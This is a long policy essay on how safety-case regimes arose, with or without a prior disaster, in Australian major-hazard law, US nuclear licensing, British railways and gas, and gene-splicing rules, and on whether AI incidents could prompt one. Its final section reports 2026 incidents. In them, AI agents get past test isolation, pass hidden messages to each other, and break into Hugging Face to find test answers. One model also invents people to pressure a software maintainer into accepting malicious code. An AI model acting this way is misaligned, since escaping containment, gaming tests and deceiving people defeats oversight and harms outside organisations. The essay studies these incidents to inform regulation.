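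Another likely difference is that in Queensland one department was responsible for the subject and ready to act. The state had also just rewritten its laws on explosives and mining safety, so it had recent practice. In New South Wales the planning department was leading a committee of several agencies, and in 2003 its proposal was still waiting for a decision. These are reasonable guesses, since nobody appears to have studied why the two states diverged.

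Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who gave expert evidence to the Royal Commission, says in IChemE's *The Long View on Longford* (2018) that Victoria funded its regime much better than other states because of Longford, and that this made it much more effective. The staffing figures only partly support him. Victoria had one safety-case officer for every eight sites, while Queensland planned three extra staff for a programme that covered 21 sites by the end of 2002, which is about the same ratio. But Victoria also had a separate team of inspectors, 25 days of seminars for operators and workers, and 17 guidance notes.

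The other states' slowness may even have helped Victoria. Cooke and Sheers found that Victoria was competing with industry and other regulators for the few people who could assess a safety case. They wrote that the shortage would have been crippling if all the states had started at once.

### Disasters elsewhere as a motive for law

Governments sometimes legislate after disasters elsewhere. Britain tightened its chemical rules after Bhopal and Sandoz, Australia required offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha, and Queensland acted after Longford. In 2013, after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico, the European Union adopted a directive requiring offshore operators throughout its waters to report on their major hazards. These cases disprove the strict claim that a regime needs a disaster in its own territory. Western Australia's licence conditions are a second kind of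 counterexample, because they preceded both Longford and the state's own gas crisis in June 2008, when a pipeline explosion at Varanus Island cut off about 30% of its gas supply. However, separate petroleum laws covered that pipeline.

Britain did not copy Norway after the *Kielland* accident, and most of Australia took eight years or more to copy Victoria. The *Kielland* may have been easy to discount because it was a structural failure, which British offshore law already dealt with. An official in London could have concluded that Britain needed better certificates. Nothing about the accident suggested that a gas fire might destroy a platform.

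A foreign disaster seems to be most effective when it prompts people who already have the power to act and a text to use. Amending a regulation or adding a licence condition takes much less political effort than creating a regulator or moving an industry from one department to another. Piper Alpha brought about this larger kind of change in Britain, and an accident abroad probably could not have.

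All the borrowed regimes also derived from one created after a disaster. Western Australia acted before Longford, but it used a standard modelled on European law named after the Seveso disaster. AI legislators have no such regime to copy, because no country has yet built one in response to an AI catastrophe. They may still be able to copy one another. The largest AI companies sell the same models in many countries, so once one big market requires a safety case, these companies might prefer other markets to require the same one, as Queensland's oil companies did.

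## Nuclear power, railways and gene splicing: rules made before an accident

In the mid-1950s, before any American company had built a nuclear power station, the United States began requiring companies to show that their stations would be safe. The accident at Three Mile Island came more than twenty years later, in 1979. British railways came under safety-case law in 1994 because the government was breaking them up for sale. American biologists worked under limits on gene splicing from 1976, after leading scientists in the field had asked for them. These are the strongest candidates for regimes built in advance, although a sceptic could find an earlier disaster behind at least two of them.

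### Imagining the worst accident

After the Second World War the US government kept nuclear technology to itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency that owned the country's reactors and nuclear fuel. In June 1947 the AEC set up the Reactor Safeguard Committee, a group of outside experts chaired by the physicist Edward Teller, to judge how dangerous its reactors were.

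Teller thought trial and error was out of the question because one bad release could endanger a whole city. *Controlling the Atom*, a history of early nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), quotes him as saying that "the trials had to be on paper because actual errors could be catastrophic". Wildavsky's later case for learning from mistakes doesn't really answer this, since he had in mind mistakes that people could recover from.

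The committee asked each designer to imagine the worst possible accident and to design equipment that would prevent it. The members then tried to think of a worse one. If they found a plausible accident that the designer had missed, they treated the analysis as inadequate. The first engineer on the committee disliked this and wanted safeguards to rest on experience, but there was hardly any. He resigned after the first meeting.

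By 1951 the AEC had turned the method into a standard document, the hazards summary report. Each report had to list the reactor's known hazards, with the experiments and calculations behind each judgement, and estimate how much radioactive material would escape if a safeguard failed. It also covered earthquakes, drainage, weather and the number of people living nearby. The report was in effect a safety case, which British chemical plants did not have to write until 1984.

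The committee could only advise, and the AEC did not ask it how to balance safety against the rest of the reactor programme. But its advice was influential, and Teller's friends, impatient for progress, called it the "Committee for Reactor Prevention".

The first reactor outside the government went through a similar process. *Part II*, an essay by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, describes how North Carolina State College wanted to put a research reactor on a busy campus. The college needed approval before it could commit the money, but it had not finished the design. The AEC let construction begin once the college had dealt with the most important safety questions, then withheld the enriched uranium until the remaining questions were settled and the reactor had been inspected. The reactor started up in September 1953. No licensing statute for reactors existed yet, but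 control of the fuel gave the AEC much the same power.

### The 1954 Act and "reasonable assurance"

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) attributes this mainly to the Cold War. Officials feared that the Soviet Union, or even Britain, would develop civilian nuclear power first, and they wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. The country had no urgent need for the electricity, and no reactor accident had put safety on the agenda.

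The Act made the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting nuclear power, and protecting the public from it. It also set up a two-step licensing procedure, borrowed from the 1934 law on broadcasting. A company needed a construction permit before it could build a plant, then an operating licence before it could load fuel.

A company could get a construction permit without submitting a final design, but it had to give "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant at the chosen site without undue risk to the public. It could supply missing technical information later. The AEC's staff reviewed the application, as did the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had replaced Teller's committee in 1953. The five commissioners then decided whether to grant the permit, and could later suspend or revoke a licence.

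On paper, US nuclear rules by 1956 required operators to submit a safety case and have it accepted, and they gave the regulator the power to stop operations. Britain's 1984 chemical regime was weaker because operators did not need anyone to accept their safety reports.

The safety standard was the weak point, because engineers did not yet know how long steel would last inside a reactor or how uranium and water would react in an accident. Every design was also different, so the AEC had few general rules and judged each application separately. C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the advisory committee, told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

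Few people were available to evaluate hazards. When the AEC's hazard evaluation group joined its licensing division in 1955, it consisted of an engineer, a physicist and two secretaries, although it had 14 professionals within a year. McCullough spent about a year as the division's deputy director in charge of hazard evaluation, while still chairing the committee that was supposed to check its work independently. Mazuzan and Walker report that some committee members were uneasy about his holding both roles.

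The AEC was at least as worried about regulating too much as too little. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the great danger was that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Congress shared the concern. The Act required the AEC to impose on early power reactors only the minimum regulation consistent with public health and safety, and members of the congressional oversight committee repeatedly urged the agency to keep licensing simple and quick.

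Libby's fear had some basis, because the industry was hesitant. By August 1955, only five companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants. But companies worried mainly about cost and liability. A management conference concluded in 1957 that the industry would probably offer no quick profits for a decade, and relaxing the safety rules could not have changed that.

### The reactor near Detroit

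In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company (PRDC), a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, much more complicated than the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The advisory committee privately told the AEC that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at this site without endangering the public. It also doubted that PRDC could answer the open questions within its planned schedule.

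The disagreement came out by accident in June, at congressional hearings on the AEC's budget. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, wanted to show that private industry was making progress. He said that PRDC had spent $8 million and would break ground on 8 August, and that he would attend the ceremony. The AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, revealed the advisory committee's doubts. When the governor of Michigan asked for the committee's report, the AEC refused.

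On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one to issue the permit, with Murray against. They added the word "conditional", meaning PRDC would have to resolve the safety questions before it could operate. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit on this basis, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme.

Licensing in two steps lets a company start building before all the answers are available, which is sensible with a new technology. The main danger is that by the time the regulator has the answers, the company has spent most of the money, and refusing the operating licence means leaving a finished plant idle. A regulator that also has a duty to promote the industry will find refusing especially hard.

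Labour unions challenged the permit and won in the appeals court in 1960, but the Supreme Court upheld the AEC in 1961. The reactor, by then named Fermi 1, started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. The plate was part of a safety feature that PRDC had added late in the project. Nobody was hurt, and almost no radioactive material escaped.

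The dispute changed the law long before any of the reactor's fuel melted. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, had his staff consider whether to separate regulation from promotion. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because there were too few qualified people to staff two agencies. Instead, they proposed making the advisory committee permanent by statute, publishing its reports on licence applications and holding a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC opposed all three proposals, but Anderson attached them to a bill the agency badly wanted.

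### WASH-740 and the Price-Anderson Act

That bill was about insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but a serious accident near a city might cost much more. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on a plant near Chicago if the government did not help.

The AEC asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to work out how bad an accident could be. Its March 1957 report, WASH-740, assumed a large reactor about 30 miles from a major city. In the worst case, in which half of the radioactive products in the core escaped in unfavourable weather, it estimated 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage. The experts whom the Brookhaven team consulted could give only rough guesses at the probability, ranging from one in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year.

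In August 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million available from private insurers. The combined $560 million was 8% of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Walker and Wellock write that Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, because he did not want to give the industry a "blank check". The Act also included his three licensing reforms, which the AEC accepted to avoid endangering the insurance.

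The industry's need for insurance gave Congress bargaining power, which it used to get stricter licensing without waiting for an accident. Still, the main result was to make reactors easier to build, which looks odd as a response to an estimate of 3,400 deaths. Brookhaven revisited the study in 1964–65 for the bigger reactors that utilities were then ordering, and estimated as many as 45,000 deaths. The AEC did not publish those results until 1973, which is the best evidence that its duty to promote nuclear power was damaging its work as a regulator.

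### Whether the atomic bombings were the disaster

An obvious objection to the nuclear example is that a disaster came before the rules. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed well over 100,000 people, and Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act within a year. The people who wrote safety rules for reactors therefore did not have to persuade legislators that radiation was dangerous.

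The bombings clearly explain the 1946 Act, but that was mainly a law about weapons and secrecy, and Congress fought largely over whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge. The 1954 Act relaxed the government's control, and its supporters mostly talked about the benefits of the peaceful atom. Public fear left over from the war does not seem to have produced the safety rules. Walker and Wellock report that the few early opinion polls were highly favourable to nuclear power, as was nearly all the press coverage. Public anxiety about radiation grew in the late 1950s, mostly because of fallout from weapons tests, and led the AEC to tighten its radiation limits.

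The AEC's experts could also draw on lessons from smaller accidents. Careless use of X-rays and radium had injured and killed people for decades, and an American committee recommended the first numerical limit on exposure in 1934. A Canadian research reactor had partially melted down in December 1952, without killing anyone. These events fell well short of a defining disaster for nuclear power stations.

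A more damaging objection is that licensing was easy because the state owned the whole industry. In 1954 no company had a nuclear power station to protect, because private firms could not legally own a reactor. They also needed the AEC's fuel and secret data, so a licence gave them a freedom they had never had. AI companies today are much more like the druggists who fought the American drug bill in the 1930s. Those druggists were already selling medicines, and the bill could only make business harder for them.

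This objection limits what the nuclear example can prove about other industries, but it does not show that the regime came late. American reactor licensing was binding law that required a safety case and the regulator's acceptance of it, and it included a power to stop the activity. A small staff applied it, and no accident at a power reactor had prompted it. The strict claim that a disaster must always come first is therefore false, unless the atomic bombings count as one.

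### What Three Mile Island exposed

Congress eventually separated regulation from promotion. It abolished the AEC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its licensing work in January 1975. No reactor disaster prompted this either, although the AEC had lost much of the public's trust.

Two months later, a technician using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor. It drew attention to the possibility that a single fault could knock out several safety systems meant to back one another up.

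On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The instruments did not clearly show what was happening. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misunderstood the situation and cut its flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted.

The containment building held, and fewer than 20 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131 escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident. So the physical defences that the AEC had required in the 1960s worked, even in an accident that its experts had not expected.

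The AEC and NRC had not expected an accident like Three Mile Island because they assumed that the most likely cause of a loss of coolant was a break in a large pipe, the kind of event people think of when asked for the worst thing that could happen. At Three Mile Island, a small mechanical fault became serious because trained people did the wrong thing for hours. Teller's method of imagining the worst accident was good for designing thick walls and backup pumps, but less good at predicting what a confused crew would do.

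The regulators had also missed the warnings. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. They noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes, and the reactor was at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. Walker and Wellock write that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the information together or passed it on.

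Most of the NRC's corrections dealt with these gaps. The NRC made operator training, testing and licensing stricter, encouraged companies to use simulators, and stationed at least two inspectors at each site. A new office began reviewing what went wrong at operating plants. During the accident about 144,000 people left their homes amid conflicting official statements, so the NRC also required companies to have an evacuation plan for the area within ten miles of each plant.

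The evacuation rule depended on state and local governments, so they could block a plant by refusing to take part, which the NRC had not wanted. New York did this to the Shoreham plant on Long Island. The company, which had held a construction permit since 1973, eventually gave up a finished reactor in return for concessions from the state. Massachusetts tried the same with Seabrook, just across its border in New Hampshire. In 1988 the NRC decided it could evaluate the operator's own plan instead, on the assumption that officials would help in a real emergency, and Seabrook got its licence.

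By then licensing took so long that the NRC wanted to combine the two steps into one, which would require a largely complete design at the start. The 1950s procedure had suited a technology that was still changing, but it became a burden once companies knew what they wanted to build.

Libby's fear and his critics' fear were both partly justified, at different times. Until 1979 the regime was too weak on operators, emergency planning and learning from near misses, and later it was arguably too slow. Early licensing did not prevent the industry from growing to about a hundred reactors. American utilities placed their last reactor order of the period in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident did not end the growth in orders.

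### Britain licensed reactors after a fire

Britain had a serious nuclear accident before it had a law on licensing reactors. In October 1957, a reactor at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, caught fire. The government had built it to make plutonium for weapons, and no outside regulator had ever examined it. The fire spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland, and the authorities stopped the sale of milk from an area of about 200 square miles. While the reactor's chimneys were being built, the physicist John Cockcroft had insisted on adding filters at the top. People at the site called them "Cockcroft's follies" until the fire, when they reduced the contamination.

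An official committee under Sir Alexander Fleck then recommended an inspectorate for civil reactors, and in 1959 Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act, which required a licence for each commercial site. Like Price-Anderson, the Act also dealt with insurance, and it limited an operator's liability to £5 million.

The new Act covered the power stations that the electricity boards were building, the first of which did not start operating until 1962. It did not apply to Windscale, because it exempted the Atomic Energy Authority's own sites. Britain therefore responded to a fire at a military reactor by licensing its commercial reactors before any of them had an accident. A law of some kind was probably coming even without the fire, because the boards would still have needed some arrangement for insurance.

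Ownership explains the difference between the two countries better than caution does. The United States needed a licensing law as soon as it let private companies into the industry. In Britain, public bodies built and ran all the reactors, and a government may see no need for licences for a long time if it trusts its own engineers.

### British railways: a regime that came with privatisation

Ownership also explains the timing of Britain's railway rules. Until 1994 a single public corporation, British Rail, ran the tracks, signals, trains and stations. The government then split it up between a new company, Railtrack, which took over the tracks and signals, and separate companies that would run the trains. A problem involving two companies, such as a badly placed signal that confused drivers, might then be neither company's responsibility.

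*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* made a safety case a condition of running a railway. They also implemented a European directive on opening up access to tracks. Each company had to set out its risk assessment, its management system, and its arrangements for training, investigating accidents and passing safety information to other companies. It had to follow the procedures in its safety case or face criminal penalties, and it had to review the whole document at least every three years. Existing railways had two years to get their safety cases accepted. HSE had already accepted Railtrack's by October 1994, according to Hansard (1994).

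The Clapham Junction crash weakens the claim that this was regulation in advance. Trains collided near the London station on 12 December 1988, five months after Piper Alpha, killing 35 people. Staff doing resignalling work had left in place a wire they should have removed. When someone accidentally moved it, it made an electrical connection that sent false messages to a signal. The inquiry made 93 recommendations, some of them about how British Rail managed safety, according to Hansard (1989). RAIB's *Report 19/2018* (2018), a statement by the head of Britain's rail accident investigators, calls Clapham a turning point in the history of the railways.

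The Clapham crash changed how British Rail tested its signalling and made safety management a familiar subject, but it did not lead to a safety-case law in the next five years, while British Rail was still one organisation. Privatisation prompted the 1994 safety-case rules, which took their method from the offshore and chemical industries. Passengers had been dying in railway accidents since the 1830s, and the government had inspected railways since 1840, so the rules were early only in relation to the new danger of splitting the railway into separate companies.

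They handled that danger badly because Railtrack, not HSE, accepted the train companies' safety cases. HSE accepted Railtrack's own case, and to do so it had to be satisfied with the whole case for health and safety. Railtrack only had to be satisfied that a train company's procedures would let Railtrack meet its own duties. HSE received a copy of each case that Railtrack accepted, but nobody outside the train company had to accept its argument as a whole. Railtrack also depended on the fees these companies paid to use its tracks.

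On 19 September 1997 a Great Western express passed red signals at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train crossing its path. Seven passengers died. Railway Gazette reported that the driver had been packing his bag and that both of the train's safety systems were switched off: the standard system that warns drivers about signals, and automatic train protection, which can apply the brakes itself. A court fined Great Western £1.5 million, then a record for a health and safety offence.

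The response to the Southall crash was slow. The public inquiry did not open until 20 September 1999, two years after the crash. In August 1999 the government had published regulations requiring trains to have equipment that could stop them at red signals, but the rules would not take effect until January 2000, and companies then had several more years to fit the equipment.

On 5 October 1999, fifteen days after the Southall inquiry opened, a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove and collided with an express. Thirty-one people died and more than 400 were injured. Drivers had passed the same signal at red eight times in about six years. Lord Cullen, who had also investigated Piper Alpha, led the inquiry. He called Railtrack's response to earlier incidents "a lamentable failure", according to The Independent, and found that its many groups working on similar problems had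 caused confusion. He also criticised Thames Trains for removing the emergency hammers from its carriages.

A safety case might have caught this. Railtrack's safety case had to show that the company had adequate arrangements for investigating incidents that could endanger people, and on paper it had them. The near misses were recorded and went to several committees, but nobody moved the signal or made it easier to see.

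In 2000 the government took away Railtrack's power to accept safety cases. Under the new regulations, HSE accepted every case, and Railtrack, which ran the tracks, could only recommend acceptance. Turner (2024), writing for the rail regulator ORR, lists the bodies that followed: a safety standards board in 2003 and an independent accident investigator in 2005. In 2006 the government replaced the safety-case regulations to carry out a European directive, and ORR took over rail safety from HSE. Railway companies no longer write a safety case, but to operate they still need a certificate or authorisation based on their safety management system.

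### The gas regulations of 1996

Britain's Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996 also belong on the list, with much the same reservations. British Gas had supplied nearly every home until a 1995 Act let competitors use its pipes. The regulations banned any company from carrying gas through the network until HSE had accepted its safety case. They also created a single coordinator with authority over all the companies in a supply emergency. If pressure fails across a district, pilot lights go out, and gas can leak into homes when the supply returns. One company could manage this risk by itself, but competing companies might each leave it to the others.

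Gas had killed people before, including eight in an explosion at a block of flats in Putney in 1985. But the opening of the gas market determined when the rules were made, and the safety case requirement came from offshore law. HSE was responsible for accepting the safety cases from the start, so the gas rules avoided the main flaw in the railway rules.

The first severe test came in December 1999, when gas from a corroded iron main exploded under a house in Larkhall, Scotland, killing a family of four. The pipeline company's records wrongly described the pipe as plastic. Acceptance cannot make up for an operator not knowing what pipes it has. After the explosion, HSE pressed for a thirty-year programme to replace old iron mains near buildings. A court fined the company £15 million in 2005.

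### Gene splicing: limits that scientists asked for

Gene splicing is the clearest case in one respect, because the rules appeared before anyone had been harmed. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was planning to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after another scientist telephoned to object that the bacteria might escape and spread the genes to people. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a fairly easy way to splice genes into bacteria, and many laboratories could then do the kind of experiment Berg had postponed.

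In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the work. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and that a few should wait. Lawyers at the meeting had warned them that they could be liable if somebody fell ill, which seems to have helped them agree.

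The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms like those used for the deadliest germs. They also required weakened bacteria for riskier work, so that anything that escaped would probably die. They banned six kinds of experiment, such as splicing genes from highly dangerous organisms. Researchers had to submit their planned work and precautions to a local committee for review, and to report accidents.

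The guidelines lacked the legal force of a major-hazard regime. The NIH could withdraw funding but had no power to stop an experiment, and private companies did not have to comply. Congress considered several bills in 1977 that would have covered everyone, but none passed. By then, many biologists had decided that the danger was smaller than they had feared, and they lobbied against the bills. But the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, halted the riskier experiments for several months in 1976 and passed its own ordinance in 1977.

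Britain made its rules binding. In 1978 ministers used the Health and Safety at Work Act to require laboratories to notify the authorities before doing genetic manipulation. They did this four years before using the same Act to make chemical plants notify HSE, even though chemical plants had already killed people and genetic manipulation had not. It probably helped that few laboratories were involved and that the scientists were willing. British officials had also had a recent scare in 1973, when smallpox escaped from a London laboratory and killed two people.

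The American guidelines turned out to be stricter than necessary. Some of the evidence came from experiments that tested the danger directly. In one, NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which were much less infectious than the virus. This is far better evidence than a few years without an accident. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1978 and again in 1980, and within a few years most experiments needed no special approval.

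The strict guidelines delayed some research. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to splice the human insulin gene had to use a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England. They worked there for weeks under heavy restrictions, then found that they had contaminated their samples with rat genes. Meanwhile a rival group working with the company Genentech made human insulin from synthetic DNA, which the guidelines treated as less dangerous. But the delay lasted a few years at most, and the field grew quickly afterwards.

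### Why governments could act without a disaster

Nearly everyone subject to these rules wanted something from the government at the time. Power companies wanted nuclear fuel and insurance, train companies wanted contracts to run services, gas suppliers wanted to use British Gas's pipes, and biologists wanted grants. Meeting a safety requirement was one of the conditions. Such a condition is easier to accept than a new burden on an existing business. Queensland's oil companies were unusual in welcoming a new requirement, which they did because it simplified the rules they already had.

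In three of the cases, the legislature was also rewriting the law for other reasons. Congress had to set the terms on which companies could own reactors, and Parliament had to decide who would be responsible for signals once British Rail was broken up. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. Adding a safety-case requirement to a bill that a government is determined to pass is much easier than passing a separate safety bill.

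A government that regulates an industry while launching it tends to give the job to somebody who wants the launch to go well. The AEC had to make nuclear power succeed, Railtrack depended on the companies whose safety cases it accepted, and the NIH paid for the research it was restricting. Where the nuclear and railway rules were wrong, they were mostly too weak, and in both industries the people in charge received reports of near misses and did little about them.

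The NIH had a similar conflict, yet its first rules were too strict. One likely reason is that the scientists who understood the work best raised the alarm themselves, whereas the AEC's expert committee could only advise commissioners who wanted to go ahead. Biologists could also test their fears cheaply, with bacteria and mice, but nobody could melt down a full-sized reactor as a test.

The NIH could correct its mistake within a few years because its guidelines were only conditions on grants, which it could change without Congress. EPA could also act without Congress when it rescinded most of the prevention rules it had made after the explosion at West, but it had no comparable experiments showing that the danger was smaller than people had thought.

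## Whether AI incidents would work as a warning

Governments have less to offer AI companies than they had to offer the first nuclear power companies, so pressure for a major-hazard regime will probably have to come from somewhere else. Many people expect it to come from an accident.

People who expect an AI accident to lead to a major-hazard regime assume that the accident will be survivable, that people will notice it and blame AI for it, and that governments will respond with rules that deal with the real danger. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a country that waits for a disaster may suffer one and still not get the regime. In 2026 several AI companies and a British government institute disclosed incidents that partly test these assumptions, although none is known to have injured anyone.

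### What a warning would need

People who write about AI risk have suggested eight conditions that an event would have to meet to bring about effective action:

1. It is reasonably likely to happen at all.
2. It happens while there is still time to act.
3. It is visceral, meaning that people feel its effects or can easily picture them.
4. It is sudden, so people don't adjust to it little by little.
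5. It surprises people enough to change their minds.
6. People attribute it to AI.
7. It causes a backlash against unrestricted AI development, rather than a demand for more AI.
8. Somebody has a suitable response ready.

The condition about backlash matters more for AI than it did for chemicals. A government that has suffered an AI-assisted attack may well decide that it needs better AI to defend itself, whereas nobody responded to the Flixborough explosion by demanding more cyclohexane.

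A pandemic engineered with AI's help would be horrifying, but it would probably be too hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a chatbot had helped make a virus would be even harder. The company might have deleted the conversations, or the culprit might have used a downloaded model that no company was monitoring. A strong backlash against AI would also be unlikely, because governments would want AI to help design vaccines. They would have little time for AI law while coping with a severe outbreak.

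Military uses of AI make poor warnings for other reasons. Armed forces have adopted AI gradually and partly in secret, so there may never be a single moment that shocks the public. Film of an armed robot confronting a crowd might shock people, but they could easily blame the police or the manufacturer. Rival governments will also want any weapon that works well.

A cyberattack on an essential service looks more promising as a warning. In May 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, and drivers queued for petrol, though the attack had done no physical damage. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration, which already had authority over pipelines, ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks. By contrast, a 2015 attack that cut off electricity to about 230,000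 Ukrainians for a few hours made little lasting impression outside the security profession. The main weaknesses of a cyberattack as a warning about AI are that people already expect cyberattacks and that AI is an obvious defence against them.

The most dangerous systems may be the least likely to give a warning. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that an AI far more capable than people would not make a clumsy attempt that they could stop. A survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a weapon, the developer could say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick. The argument is strongest if AI jumps quickly from clumsy to unstoppable. If AI improves more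 gradually, there should be a period when models can do serious things against their developers' wishes but still get caught. The 2026 incidents look like part of such a period.

### Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19

International agreements are usually harder to reach than national laws, but the effects of past warnings are easier to see in them. The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout before the Soviet government had admitted anything. Within five months governments had adopted two treaties, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and one on providing help after one. They moved quickly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, included both the Soviet Union and Western countries, and employed people who could draft a treaty. Neither treaty required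 anyone to run a reactor more safely, and governments did not adopt a treaty on plant safety until 1994.

The Three Mile Island accident, whose harm stayed inside one country, led to no treaty. Fukushima has the same severity rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale, but it led only to a non-binding action plan.

The ozone layer is the most encouraging precedent for acting before a disaster. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy it, and the industry resisted regulation for about ten years. In May 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol to limit the gases. They did so although nobody could identify a person the hole had killed. But governments had signed a framework treaty two months before the hole was reported, and DuPont,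 the largest producer, came to support international limits while it was developing substitutes.

COVID-19 killed millions of people, yet governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty. The treaty has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States. *Will there be warning shots?* adds that research to make viruses more dangerous was still largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025, even though experts had not ruled out a laboratory leak as the pandemic's cause.

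These cases are few and famous, so they can't show how much each condition matters, but they suggest that the number of deaths is a poor predictor of the response. A clear cause, harm that crosses borders, an institution that can call a meeting and a nearly finished text all seem to help. AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the largest AI powers are rivals.

### The incidents of July 2026

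In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had meant to isolate the models from the internet and, in most cases, from one another. The models got around the controls, left messages for each other, and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents (copies of a model working on their own) ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

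No human told them to do this, and it did not raise their scores. Many of the agents had already found the answer they needed but misunderstood how OpenAI would mark the test. Some agents read what the others were doing and refused to join in.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message system and reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff repaired it, but those in charge did not know about the messages or understand what they meant, so the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI had attacked it, but did not know whose AI it was. OpenAI's own security alarm went off on 19 July, and two days later the company admitted that its models were responsible.

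The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier AI. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models in a simulated network. In ten runs, an agent also acted against real people or organisations, which the testers had not intended. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

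The institute found no resulting harm, and it stopped all the runs within an hour of its alarm on 28 July. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so it had not escaped, and they had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. But the institute conceded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant.

Other cases came out over the summer. Meta said that one of its models had also hacked real systems during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models entered other organisations' systems after a test environment meant to be offline was left connected by mistake. The earliest was in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 records, missed some relevant ones.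 It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. In September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a framework for reporting them (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*).

### How the incidents compare with Flixborough

All three events in the table below happened, so it leaves out the first condition.

| Condition | Flixborough, 1974 | Hugging Face breach, 2026 | UK institute's test, 2026 |
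|---|---|---|---|
| In time to act | Yes, for other plants | Probably | Probably |
| Visceral | 28 dead | Stolen code and data | No harm found |
| Sudden | One explosion | Several days, with details emerging over weeks | Four days, public a week later |
| Unexpected | By the public; inspectors had warned since 1967 | By the public; some staff had seen similar behaviour | By the institute as well as the public |
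| Attributed | To the plant, at once | To OpenAI's models, five days after the victim's announcement | To the models, though the test conditions contributed |
| Backlash | Demands for stricter control | Calls for curbs, and for AI to help defenders | Worry among policymakers about how companies contain models |
| Response ready | Safety Bill in Parliament; Robens proposals | State disclosure laws; no agreed federal bill | An institute that could change its own tests, but not regulate companies |

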